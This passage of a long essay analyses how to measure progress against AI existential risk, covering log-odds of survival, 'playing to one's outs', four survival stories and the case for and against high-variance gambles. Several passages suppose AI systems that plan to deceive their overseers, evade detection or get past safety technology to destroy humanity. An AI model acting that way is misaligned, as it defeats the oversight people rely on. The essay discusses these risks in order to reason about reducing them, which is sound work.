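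The post drew more than 500 comments. In one popular reply, a reader said that helping humanity die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up. Another reader decided to work on alignment after realising that the experts had no plan. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, grants for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, but finds Yudkowsky's framing depressing. One commenter would have kept the idea but replaced "dignity" with "heroism".

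*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* is more sympathetic. It observes that people who see no decent chance of reaching a goal often do nothing, even when some actions would help more than others. They could talk themselves into hope, but one false belief tends to corrupt others and lead to bad predictions. Changing the goal from survival to better log-odds of survival should do less damage, though the post concedes that the two goals may sometimes call for different actions. These are claims about psychology, and the only evidence for them is what a few readers reported about themselves.

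### What a bit is worth

The table shows how much difference one more bit makes from four starting points.

| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points | Bits needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 0 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | – |

Suppose humanity starts with a 0.1% chance of survival and gains ten bits. The first five raise the chance to 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6% and 3.1%. The next five raise it to 6%, 11%, 20%, 34% and 51%. The first five bits add three percentage points in total and the last five add nearly 48, but the later gains would have been far smaller without the early ones.

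This makes it awkward to divide credit in percentage points. If ten groups contribute one bit each, removing any one of them leaves nine bits and a 34% chance of survival. Each group can truthfully claim to have raised the chance of survival by about 17 points, but the ten claims add up to 167 points when the total gain was only about 50. In log-odds, the ten contributions add up to the total of ten bits.

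The sum works only if the groups' contributions multiply the odds independently. Two teams that find the same flaw in an AI system achieve no more than one. A large gain on one part of the problem may also be a small gain overall. In the earlier example, safety research had a 50% chance of succeeding and companies had a 2% chance of using the results, so completely solving the research problem would add only one bit to the log-odds of survival.

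### Agreement between optimists and pessimists

A second advantage is that people with very different estimates might agree about how much a project helps. One commenter, who disliked most of the post but liked the measure, imagines a theoretical breakthrough that lowers the commenter's own p(doom) from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The commenter's drop is ten times as large in percentage points, but the gains in log-odds are similar, at 1.2 bits for the commenter and 1.0 for Yudkowsky.

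Another reader compares this to opening a combination lock without knowing how many dials it has. Learning the first digit makes a guess ten times as likely to succeed, a gain of about 3.3 bits. That gain is the same whether the lock has three dials or ten, so the optimist and the pessimist disagree only about how many digits are left.

But these two agree about how the lock works, while people who disagree about alignment research often disagree about whether a result is one of the digits at all. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that almost everybody in the field was doing work that would predictably be useless against a superintelligence. He would have given much of that work close to zero bits, while the people doing it presumably thought it was worth more. Scoring in log-odds removes disagreement that comes from different starting estimates, but not disagreement that comes from different views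 of the problem.

### The coherence objection

When the results of each option are known, the option with the better chance of survival always has the higher log-odds, because log-odds rise with probability. But when the results are uncertain, the option with the highest average log-odds may not be the one with the best overall chance of survival.

A commenter on the post gives an example. One option leads to a 0.5% chance of survival for certain. The other leads to 0.1% or 1%, with an even chance of each. The overall chance of survival under the second option is

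(0.1% + 1%)/2 = 0.55%,

so it is the better option, by four million expected lives. Its average log-odds are

(−9.96 − 6.63)/2 = −8.30 bits,

which corresponds to a probability of only 0.32%. The certain 0.5% scores −7.64 bits, so anyone who maximises average log-odds picks the worse option.

This violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. If survival and catastrophe are the only two outcomes, the axioms require people to prefer the option with the highest overall chance of survival, regardless of how many stages it takes to resolve the uncertainty.

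The same flaw can make information look harmful. Before anybody learns whether the chance of survival is 0.1% or 1%, it is 0.55%, or −7.50 bits. Finding out lowers the expected score to −8.30 bits, so under the rule it is better not to know. Now suppose the information would help, because people who learn that the chance is 0.1% can switch to a backup plan that gives 0.2%. Finding out then raises the overall chance of survival from 0.55% to 0.60%, but still lowers the expected score by 0.3 bits.

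Averaging log-odds makes people too cautious when the odds of survival are below even and too willing to take risks when they are above even. For example, an even gamble between a 99% and a 99.9% chance of survival scores higher than a guaranteed 99.5% chance, although the gamble's overall chance of survival is lower, at 99.45%.

The error also affects decisions about which research to support. In the earlier example, someone thinks there is an 85% chance that AI safety is very hard, with 1% survival, and a 10% chance that it is middling, with 50% survival. Suppose one project would add one bit only if the problem is very hard, and another would add one bit only if it is middling. The first scores 0.85 bits on average and the second only 0.10, but the first raises her overall chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points and the second raises it by 1.7. Choosing by average bits would therefore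 lead her to support work suited to the world she expects, where survival is unlikely with or without the project, over work suited to the world in which the project is most likely to matter.

An easy fix is to calculate the overall probability of survival under each option first, then convert it to log-odds. The options then rank the same as they would by probability, and log-odds become a harmless choice of unit. One reader compares this to money, which people measure in dollars without having to value every dollar equally.

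The drawback of this repair is that bits no longer add up so neatly. Work that added 0.29 bits at every level of difficulty would raise the same person's overall chance of survival from 10.8% to 11.5%, a gain of only 0.10 bits.

### The bankroll reply

Yudkowsky answered the objection in the comments. He said that people should aim for a higher probability of survival in the long run, and that improving the log-odds is a good rule for the short run, at least while survival is very unlikely. He compared following this rule to staking only part of one's money on each bet.

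His example is a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the gambler's money and a 49% chance of bankrupting her. Staking everything once raises her expected wealth by 2%. Doing so ten times in a row raises it by 22%, but leaves her only a 0.12% chance of having any money left. According to *Weird Things About Money*, the strategy with the highest expected winnings generally ends, almost surely, in ruin within a few rounds. The Kelly criterion, which chooses stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, would have her stake 2% of her money each time.

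Yudkowsky gives three conditions for treating survival in the same way. People must expect later chances to improve the log-odds, they must not expect those chances to add a lump sum of probability, and the game must last until returns diminish, as they do when the chance of survival gets close to 100%.

We can test his reply on the objector's own example. Suppose people choose now between the certain 0.5% and the gamble, and later work adds the same number of bits whichever they choose.

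| Bits gained later | Survival after the certain 0.5% | Survival after the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.55% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 13.8% |
| 8 | 56% | 46% |
| 10 | 84% | 71% |

If later work will add only a few bits, it multiplies all the probabilities by about the same amount, and the gamble remains the better choice. If it will add many, the gamble's lucky branch gets close to 100% and can gain little more, while the unlucky branch remains far lower. The cautious choice is then much better, and comparing average log-odds leads to the right choice. The better option switches at about five bits.

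The objector replied that anyone who expects to gain log-odds later should already have raised her estimate of survival. If someone will reach a 0.5% chance of survival now and is sure of gaining eight more bits later, her p(doom) is 44%, since 99.5% is the risk only if the later work never happens. Because an all-things-considered estimate already includes the later work, the bankroll reply makes sense only for estimates that leave it out.

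Yudkowsky's own forecast also seems to undermine his reply. He expected a handful of projects to add a few bits, followed by bad news and then everybody's death, and according to the table, a few bits are not enough.

But a small chance of a large improvement, which he calls a miracle, can rescue his argument. Suppose there is a 1% chance of gaining eight bits later, and otherwise no gain. The certain 0.5% then gives an overall survival chance of 1.06%, and the gamble gives 1.01%. The cautious choice is better even though p(doom) is about 99%, and the two options would be equal if the chance of the improvement were only about one in 200.

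This depends on the kind of miracle. If a discovery helps only people who have prepared for it, with trained teams and secure laboratories, it may multiply the odds they have already built up. If alignment turns out to be easy, so that survival is 90% likely whatever anyone did beforehand, the discovery adds to the chance of survival instead of multiplying earlier odds, and the gamble is better again. Yudkowsky expects even a miracle to require much more work, so his reply is at least consistent with his view of the problem.

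The right measure of progress also depends on how much time is left. A comment on *Money wants to be linear, but wants even more to be algorithmic* points out that a gambler with a limited number of rounds should shift gradually towards ordinary expected-utility maximisation, which is the right rule when only one round is left. A logarithmic score doesn't change as the rounds run out. Someone who expects superintelligence next year should therefore measure progress by the probability of survival itself, even if log-odds would have been a good measure ten years earlier.

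The dispute hardly matters for small projects. If every project under consideration changes the odds by a few per cent at most, and everyone starts from a single estimate, average log-odds and average probabilities rank the projects in nearly the same order. *Weird Things About Money* notes a similar effect in the Kelly criterion, which values small sums at almost their face value.

### Whether anyone can measure a bit

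When a reader asked what people could do to help, Yudkowsky suggested a market in dignity certificates. The same reader worried that measuring a project's impact so precisely might be about as hard as solving alignment, and someone else answered that rough figures would be enough. A market could combine traders' guesses, but it would still need some event to settle the bets, and whether humanity survives will be decided only once.

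In his post, Yudkowsky judges a piece of work by imagining the world without it. His example is Chris Olah's research into what happens inside neural networks. He thinks that, at best, it might let somebody warn managers that their system could be planning to deceive them, and that the managers would go ahead anyway.

This can be turned into a rough estimate, with invented figures. Suppose a tool has a 20% chance of exposing a dangerous system in time, managers have a 10% chance of acting on the warning, and acting has a 25% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The tool then rescues

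0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.5%

of the worlds that would have been lost. If survival was 1% likely without it, the chance rises to about 1.5%, a gain of 0.59 bits. If survival was 50% likely, it rises to 50.25%, a gain of 0.014 bits.

A pessimist and an optimist who agree on everything about this tool thus disagree by a factor of 40 about how many bits it is worth, but only by a factor of two in percentage points. Log-odds give a stable score to work that raises the quality of a single effort against an unknown bar, as on the success curve, but not to work that opens a separate route to survival. People have to know which kind of project they are assessing before they can expect the measure to produce agreement.

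Evidence can inform some of the figures in such an estimate. Researchers can plant hidden goals in test systems and count how often the tool finds them. What companies did after earlier internal warnings is some evidence of whether managers will act on the next one, and if they never do, the tool is worth nothing. The chance that acting prevents a catastrophe is much harder to study, because it depends on systems that don't exist yet.

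Track records are little help in judging new kinds of work. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a member of the organization admitted that comparisons with the past couldn't really help outsiders evaluate its future projects, because it intended to try things it had never done. The exception was Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which gave outsiders some evidence that MIRI could succeed at something new.

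MIRI's priorities have also changed a great deal. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky said that the difficulty was mainly technical, and that better coordination alone wouldn't save anyone. In 2024 MIRI said that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. The change may be reasonable, but it suggests that even people who have thought about the problem for decades can't say with much confidence which kind of work raises the log-odds of survival more.

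Researchers could still run a modest test by describing a specific project to people whose p(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% and asking each for the chance of survival with and without it. If their estimates of the project's benefit were closer together in bits than in percentage points, that would support measuring progress in log-odds. The test would work best for survival estimates above about 1%, because few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.2% chance, even though the difference is a whole bit.

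## Playing to one's outs

Ladish wants people to borrow a strategy from card games instead of helping humanity die with dignity. An out is a possible development that would let a losing player win. Someone who plays to her outs makes the moves that will win if one comes, even though it probably won't.

### A losing hand

In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player whose life points reach zero loses. In *Char To The Face*, Snyder describes a tournament semifinal in which Craig Jones had three points left and his opponent, Olivier Ruel, had seven. Ruel's two creatures had just taken three points from Jones and could soon take his last three. Jones held a card that could deal four points of damage, either to Ruel or to the better creature. A commentator thought he should kill the creature. Jones thought this would only delay his defeat by a turn, so he used the card on Ruel, who fell to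 three points. Jones then drew Lightning Helix, a card that deals three points of damage, and won.

Suppose that 4 of the 40 cards left in his deck were copies of Lightning Helix (an invented figure). He then had this choice.

| Jones's play | He draws another card (90%) | He draws Lightning Helix (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the creature | He loses a little later | Ruel still has four points, and Jones probably loses |
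| Hit Ruel | He loses | He wins |

Wizards of the Coast (2015), the game's publisher, uses this match to teach the strategy. It advises a losing player with one out to act as though the card is certain to come. This can't hurt her chances, because without the card she loses however she plays. The advice is therefore the same whether the deck holds four copies or one.

That reasoning requires a game that is otherwise lost, and a p(doom) of 90% doesn't describe one. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of survival, and some helpful development has a 5% chance of happening. Preparing for it would raise the chance of survival to 50% if it happens. But the preparation would take people away from other work, so the chance would fall to 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of survival with the preparation is

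0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 5% = 7.25%,

which is worse than the original 10%. If the chance of survival had been only 0.1%, the same preparation would have raised it to at least 2.5%, even if it had ruined every other hope. Playing to a single unlikely out can therefore be right at a p(doom) of 99.9% and wrong at 90%.

### The same strategy in a different frame of mind

Ladish got the card-game comparison from Eli Rose, in a discussion of Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post. Ladish calls the strategy "identical" to Yudkowsky's and says only the frame of mind differs. The phrase "dying with dignity" makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. A good card player, by contrast, knows she will probably lose but stays careful and engaged until the game is over.

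Since nobody has a list of humanity's outs, Ladish expects that playing to them may mean spending most of one's time looking for them. People could search for approaches to alignment, recruit exceptional researchers, or look for policies that buy time and slow the race between developers. Ladish said in 2022 that he didn't know of any outs, but he was working on things that an out might require.

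Playing to one's outs differs slightly from Yudkowsky's strategy, because a card player maximises her chance of winning rather than her average log-odds. A commenter on Ladish's post notes that playing to outs can therefore avoid the coherence objection to Yudkowsky's measure.

Readers disagreed about which frame of mind works better. One reader had needed to mourn for a while but didn't want to feel that way hour to hour while working, and expected many people to work better if they thought about outs. Another preferred Yudkowsky's version because people who have already faced the likelihood of death may be less prone to panic when a real opportunity comes. Ladish is confident only that his version suits him and people like him.

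### A necessary step or a convenient assumption

A card player who acts as though she will draw Lightning Helix is assuming something unlikely, but her assumption is justified because she knows her deck and has checked that every other card loses. In his post, Yudkowsky warns against making such assumptions without checking. He describes people who have a scheme that probably won't work and reason that they may as well assume it will, since everyone is dead otherwise.

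Ladish agrees with the warning. He distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to work for humanity to survive. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it's reasonable to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail.

Suppose a plan requires a reliable test for deception in AI systems, a company that stops when its system fails the test, and governments that make other companies stop too. A researcher gives each of these an independent 20% chance, so the plan's chance of success is

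0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

She can sensibly work on the test. If she raises its chance of success to 40%, she doubles the plan's chance to 1.6%, and she can do this without believing that the company or the governments will do their part.

A colleague gives the same three figures, but finds them depressing. He assumes that the test will work, then that the company will stop, then that governments will act. Each assumption seems tolerable on its own, but together they describe a world he considers 0.8% likely. If his plan would succeed half the time in that world, its real chance of success is 0.4%. Another plan with a real 2% chance would be five times as good, but he'll reject it because he is comparing 2% with 50%.

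If the three events had a common cause, such as an accident that frightened everyone, the chance of all three could be close to 20%. People therefore need to estimate the chance that all their assumptions are true together, which requires keeping a list of them.

Yudkowsky thinks people who say they are playing to their outs usually assume away one unpleasant fact after another without keeping count. If an expected-value argument could ever justify risking everything on an improbable assumption, he writes, a person could use it exactly once. That limit ignores how probable each assumption is. Two independent assumptions at 50% leave a 25% chance, while a single assumption at 1% leaves only a 1% chance. The rule is still useful for people who have lost track of how many assumptions they have made.

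He also disputes the claim that all the hope lies in worlds where the scheme works. He places what hope he has in surprises that only well-prepared people could use. Suppose a scheme has a 1% chance of saving humanity, and unplanned surprises together have a 3% chance, but only if people are prepared. Giving up that preparation to work on the scheme would lower the chance of survival from 3% to 1%.

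### Unknown outs and conflicting plans

Card players can often identify their outs. Several commenters think this makes the comparison dangerous, because with AI, what looks like an out may not be one, and people may think of only a small share of the outs that exist. Someone who takes drastic action to pursue the only out she sees could destroy others she hasn't noticed.

Someone playing to her outs may miss one, which is that her situation is better than she thinks. A commenter points out that if this is possible, ordinary sensible play usually beats almost any special plan. The point is especially strong when estimates of AI risk are high, because much of the hope may lie in worlds where alignment is easier than expected.

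Ladish replies that raising humanity's dignity is just as hard without a route to victory. He expects that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people will have found outs and played to them. Even if he is right, that doesn't help anyone recognise an out beforehand. The same commenter says that if the advice is really to learn more about the game, people should stop talking about outs. Another compares the most promising current work to tidying a program without knowing where its bugs are, which helps with many possible problems without having to guess which one is real.

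Others fear that people will mistake a comfortable hope for an out, however clearly Ladish tells them not to. He answers that someone without an out should keep looking rather than settle for the closest thing they can find. He also thinks too few people are trying to make good plans. A leading alignment researcher told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure were making it harder to stay motivated. Ladish was unsure how common this was, and one discouraged researcher is weak evidence that discouragement is a greater danger than self-deception.

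Another problem is that a card player controls her whole side of the game. One commenter imagines 100 people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expects many of them to work at cross-purposes. Ladish replied mainly about the shortage of good plans, which doesn't answer the objection, since 100 good plans can still conflict.

The comparison can also hide what a plan costs. In a card game, winning is the only goal, so a player should take her best chance however small it is. Another commenter says that an expensive measure might be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chances by 2%, but not if it improved them by 0.02%, even if it were the best out available. (Ladish rejects crazy or violent plans as unlikely to work.)

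### Four ways to survive

Anyone looking for outs can start with the four ways humanity might survive that are described in *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026). The paper begins with an argument for doom that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each "survival story", one of these premises is false.

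| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main obstacle | What people should do if it's their best hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Building extremely powerful AI is too hard | AI is improving quickly, with a lot of money and talent behind it | Work on lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| Ban | Humanity forbids the research | Every developer gains by continuing while the others stop | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
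| Alignment | The systems' goals don't lead them to destroy humanity | AI systems and humans may compete for resources and control | Do alignment research, and treat AI systems well |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small chances of failure add up | Build tools for monitoring and shutting down AI systems |

A technical plateau is an odd out to play to, because people can do little to bring it about. Planning as though it will happen clearly relies on a comfortable assumption. The other three stories include steps people can work on. Cappelen and colleagues say that a ban, for example, requires decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and coordinate. Any one of the four stories is enough for survival, so no single one is necessary.

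The probability of doom is the probability that all four stories fail. If a, b, c and d are the chances that each story succeeds, given that the earlier ones have failed, then

p(doom) = (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d).

Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary forecasters.

| Forecaster | Plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
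| Hopes mainly for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Hopes mainly for alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.3% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The pessimist's p(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper says the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times likelier, but the optimist's probability of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. By the same formula, someone who gives all four stories equal chances and has a p(doom) of 10% must give each story a chance of about 44%. If her p(doom) is 90%, she must give each less than 3%, and she should be able to explain why all of them are so unlikely.

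Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is overconfident and that p(doom) is at least 5%. Their "doom" includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years. That timescale matters a great deal for oversight, because with a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year, humanity has a 98% chance of lasting 20 years but only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000. Someone estimating the risk for the next decade could therefore be far more hopeful about oversight without disagreeing with them.

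It's easy to get the later probabilities wrong, because they depend on the earlier failures. If alignment has failed, people have to oversee systems that are in conflict with them and may be trying to escape detection. Suppose the forecaster who hopes for alignment gave oversight a 40% chance of working without taking this into account, and the right figure is 20%. Her p(doom) should then be 28.8% instead of 21.6%.

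The list may also be missing some outs, which would make the estimates too high. Dung (2025) argues in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that the list neglects futures with many superhuman AI systems, where, for instance, aligned systems might keep misaligned ones in check. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story in their reply to critics, and agree that their method gives an upper bound. They doubt that the error is large, because they think they have covered most of the plausible ways to survive. A fifth story with a 20% chance would lower 21.6% to 17.3%. But the bound holds only if the other probabilities, which are also guesses, are right.

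### When outs conflict

The survival stories also show how people playing to different outs can undermine each other's efforts. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody sees a reason to ban further research. Ten years later, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The people working on oversight had prevented the accident that might have led to a ban.

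Suppose better safety technology leads the forecaster who hopes for alignment to raise her estimate of the chance of successful oversight from 40% to 42%. Her p(doom) falls by 0.7 percentage points. If the technology also lowers the chance of a ban from 20% to 18%, her p(doom) falls by only 0.2 points.

This doesn't show that people should let accidents happen, because an accident would kill people and might not lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues note that the United States built no nuclear plants from scratch for decades after Three Mile Island, a nuclear accident that injured nobody, while cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. They think an accident is more likely to produce a ban if AI clearly caused it and developers couldn't easily have fixed the fault. In their reply to critics, they say they support using accidents that happen, not causing them.

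They do think that people who hope for a ban may have reason to prefer laws that hold companies liable after an accident over laws that require a licence before release, because licensing is more likely to prevent the accident that could prompt a ban. This is a risky way to play to an out, because it gives up some protection now for a political reaction that may never come, and that cannot come if the first serious accident kills everyone.

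Some work helps with several outs at once. A reliable way to discover what an AI system is planning would help researchers test whether it is aligned and help overseers decide when to shut it down. It could also give governments evidence for a ban before a disaster happens. Wizards of the Coast likewise advises players with more than one out to estimate the odds of each and look for a play that helps with all of them.

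## Whether high risk justifies high-variance gambles

Some people with a high p(doom) argue that humanity will probably lose anyway, so it may as well try something drastic. They are recommending a high-variance gamble, an action that makes both rescue and added harm more likely. The Magic: The Gathering player Craig Jones was in a similar position when he had nothing to lose by ignoring a creature that was about to defeat him, because losing that turn was no worse than losing the next.

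### Why a losing side wants more variance

A football team losing 1–0 in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward for a corner. This leaves its own goal empty, but losing 2–0 is no worse than losing 1–0. A team that is a goal ahead would be foolish to take that risk, because it could lose its lead.

To put numbers on this, we can use the success curve again, with a bell curve in place of the logistic distribution. If m is the expected result, b the threshold for survival and s the standard deviation, the chance of survival is

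P = Φ((m − b)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the threshold is two units above the expected result and s is 1, the chance is 2.3%. A gamble that doubles s to 2 leaves the expected result where it was, but the threshold is now only one standard deviation away, and the chance rises to 15.9%. For someone whose expected result is one unit above the threshold, the same gamble lowers the chance from 84% to 69%.

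| Chance of survival without the gamble | With the standard deviation doubled | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.1% | +6.0 |
| 2.3% | 15.9% | +13.6 |
| 10% | 26.1% | +16.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 84% | 69% | −15 |
| 90% | 73.9% | −16.1 |

In this model, the gamble makes survival more likely if p(doom) is above 50%, and it can do so even when it worsens the expected result. If the chance of survival starts at 2.3%, for example, the gamble could lower the expected result by almost two units and still improve that chance.

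The same formula describes someone who merely becomes less sure of her forecast. Her estimate also moves towards 50%, but nothing in the world has improved. To be justified, a gamble has to make very good results more likely, and an action doesn't do that just because its effects are hard to predict.

### Bold play

In the 1960s the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who needs to reach a target in an unfavourable game. Suppose she has $25 and needs $100. A bet on red at an American roulette wheel doubles the stake with a probability of 18/38 and loses it otherwise. If she bets everything, and then everything again, she succeeds with a probability of

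(18/38)² = 22%.

If she bets $1 at a time until she reaches $100 or runs out, the chance is

((20/18)^25 − 1)/((20/18)^100 − 1) = 0.03%.

Each dollar the gambler stakes loses about five cents on average. The cautious method takes about 474 bets on average, so these losses add up. Bold play means betting everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Dubins and Savage proved that no other strategy gives her a better chance of reaching the target in this game.

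If the wheel favoured her instead, with red coming up 20 times in 38, bold play would succeed only 28% of the time and $1 bets 93% of the time, so she should play as many rounds as she can.

Even a gambler who will probably fail should be cautious on this favourable wheel. If she starts with $1, she has a 10% chance of reaching $100 with small bets and about a 1.4% chance with bold play. Her chance of failure, which corresponds to p(doom), is therefore 90% with small bets and nearly 99% with bold play.

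Whether to gamble depends on how high the risk from AI is and on whether ordinary work is catching up with the danger or falling behind. Someone who expects AI systems to improve faster than safety research every year has more reason to gamble, because waiting makes her odds worse. She has less reason if she thinks safety research is slowly catching up, even if it will probably not catch up in time.

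### Not knowing the score

People who work on AI risk can't check whether they are losing, as a football team can by looking at the scoreboard, or calculate their odds, as a gambler can by counting the pockets on a roulette wheel. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked at MIRI, bases an argument against high-variance gambles on this uncertainty.

Garrabrant argues that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up. If they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do. Humanity's best hope is that they are somehow wrong, and in that case "we don't want mistaken people to take big unilateral risk-seeking actions." The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes this argument in a discussion of Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), a post that doubts governments have the right incentives to deal with existential risk.

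For example, suppose someone gives 80% credence to a bleak view, on which humanity has a 2% chance of survival, and 20% to a hopeful view, on which it has an 80% chance. A gamble would raise the chance of survival to 4% if the bleak view is right, but lower it to 60% if the hopeful view is right.

| View | Her credence | Survival without the gamble | Survival with it | Effect on overall survival (points) |
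|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleak | 80% | 2% | 4% | +1.6 |
| Hopeful | 20% | 80% | 60% | −4.0 |
| Overall | | 17.6% | 15.2% | −2.4 |

Her p(doom) is more than 82%, and she thinks the gamble would double humanity's chances in the world she probably lives in. It would still cost 192 million expected lives. If x is her credence in the bleak view, the gamble pays only when

2x > 20(1 − x),

which means that x has to be above 91%. (Anyone who maximised average log-odds would accept the gamble anyway, because it scores about half a bit on these figures.)

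Whether a gamble is justified depends heavily on how much it helps in the bleak case. Suppose it had the effects in the threshold model, raising the chance of survival from 2.3% to 15.9% on the bleak view and lowering it from 84% to 69% on the hopeful one. It would then add almost eight percentage points overall, and it would be worth taking at any credence in the bleak view above about 52%. So Garrabrant's argument doesn't rule out every gamble, but anyone proposing one has to explain why it would work so well in a world where almost everything else fails.

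### When holding back is also a gamble

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, defends drastic measures in the same discussion. He says people who want to regulate AI know how often regulation misfires, but want to try it because they think the world is even more likely to be doomed without it. Ngo replies that he generally opposes arguments of this form. Kokotajlo answers that the same objection would count against operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery.

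The comparison with surgery makes the gamble look more justified than it is in some ways. A surgeon knows roughly how many earlier patients died with the operation and without it, and her patient can refuse. Nobody has such figures for AI, and eight billion people can't all be asked for consent. But Kokotajlo is right that doing nothing isn't a neutral choice. If several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and each could end the world by mistake, the world is already taking a high-variance gamble. Drastic action to stop them may therefore narrow the range of outcomes.

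Garrabrant's warning about mistaken people also applies to the companies. An executive who thinks the risk is 5% should consider that it might be 60%, just as a pessimist should consider that it might be 5%. On the figures above, someone who is 80% confident in the bleak view should still reject the gamble because the hopeful view might be right. By the same reasoning, an optimist may have to hold back because the bleak view might be right, even if he thinks that unlikely.

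This argument is the best case for strong action at high estimates, and it supports some actions much more than others. Kokotajlo doesn't want more AI regulation in general. At a minimum, he wants companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, which would prevent secret projects. A government could repeal such a requirement if it turned out to be useless.

### Outcomes worse than the baseline

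The threshold model treats every failure as equally bad. Ngo fears that the rules favoured by people with a p(doom) above 80% could themselves cause a permanent catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies. He isn't sure how likely this is, but thinks it may be likely enough that people with a p(doom) of 10% are no longer natural allies of those above 80%.

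One commenter in the discussion would prefer human extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state. Whether or not that is right, such preferences change the arithmetic. Suppose a gamble raises the chance of a good future from 10% to 15%, but also creates a 5% chance of a lasting tyranny where there would otherwise have been extinction. If lasting tyranny counts as doom, p(doom) falls from 90% to 85%. Give extinction a value of 0 and a good future a value of 1. If tyranny is no worse than extinction, the gamble raises the expected value from 0.10 to 0.15. If tyranny is as far below extinction as a good future is above it, the expected value is

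0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.10,

and the gamble achieves nothing, although it has made doom less likely.

Both regulating AI and continuing to develop it carry a risk of tyranny. Wei Dai, another commenter, has arguably lived under totalitarianism and heard many stories about it from his parents. He thinks advanced AI makes it more likely, and supports a pause partly to allow time to deal with that danger. A third commenter reports a belief that a totalitarian state with today's surveillance technology, unlike the Soviet Union, would never fall. Wei Dai calls at least the economic part of that argument speculation, and the commenter admits he has never seen it worked out in detail.

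War is another way to make things worse, even for people who expect to die soon. Take someone who would otherwise live for 40 more years, and suppose that any AI catastrophe will come in exactly ten. A war that kills her today costs her the ten years in full and the other 30 with the probability that humanity survives AI. At a p(doom) of 10%, her expected loss is

10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37 years,

and at 90% it is

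10 + 0.1 × 30 = 13 years.

If the high estimate is right, the loss from a war is about two-thirds smaller, but the remaining third is still a loss.

### When anyone can act alone

A single person or group can take some gambles without anyone else's agreement. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a problem with such actions, which they call the unilateralist's curse. If several well-intentioned people each judge independently whether an action would help, and any of them can take it alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

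Suppose an action is harmful, with a true value of −1. Each person's estimate of its value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so each person has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking the action would help.

| Number of people who could act alone | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

If five people instead agreed to act only when most of them were in favour, the chance would fall to about 3%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg similarly recommend that people who are alone in favour of an action should give weight to the fact that others have considered it and held back. The table exaggerates the danger when everyone has read the same arguments, because they will tend to make the same mistakes, but their agreement is then also weaker evidence that they are right.

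The unilateralist's curse is worse for gambles than for most other work. A useless alignment paper wastes a researcher's time, but her colleagues can ignore it, whereas they can't escape the effects of a gamble that starts a war. The curse also applies to building superintelligence, because any company that thinks its own system is safe can go ahead, no matter how many others disagree. Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because one overly cautious person can block an action that would have saved everybody.

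### Desperate schemes

Although Yudkowsky thinks survival is extremely unlikely, he argues in his "Death With Dignity" post that harebrained schemes for saving the world usually do harm. He says the people who invent them tend to dismiss objections, so nobody fixes the faults.

He also doubts the upside, because he expects more surprises that make alignment harder than surprises that make it easier. When engineers misunderstand something about a rocket, it usually explodes rather than flying further on less fuel. If a scheme in a complicated, untested field seems to have a 40% chance of working, he gives it 0%. If it seems certain to work, even to him, he gives it perhaps 50%. Taken literally, this correction would rule out most inventions, but it's reasonable for someone who chose her scheme from a long list because it looked the most promising, since that scheme is likely to be the one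 she has overrated most.

In the comments, a reader says that people should break ordinary moral rules if doing so improves the odds of success by as little as one in 100,000. Another replies that most people misjudge effects this small, often including whether they are good or bad. If breaking a rule raises the chance of survival by one in 100,000, a one-in-1,000 chance of a side effect that lowers it by one percentage point cancels the gain.

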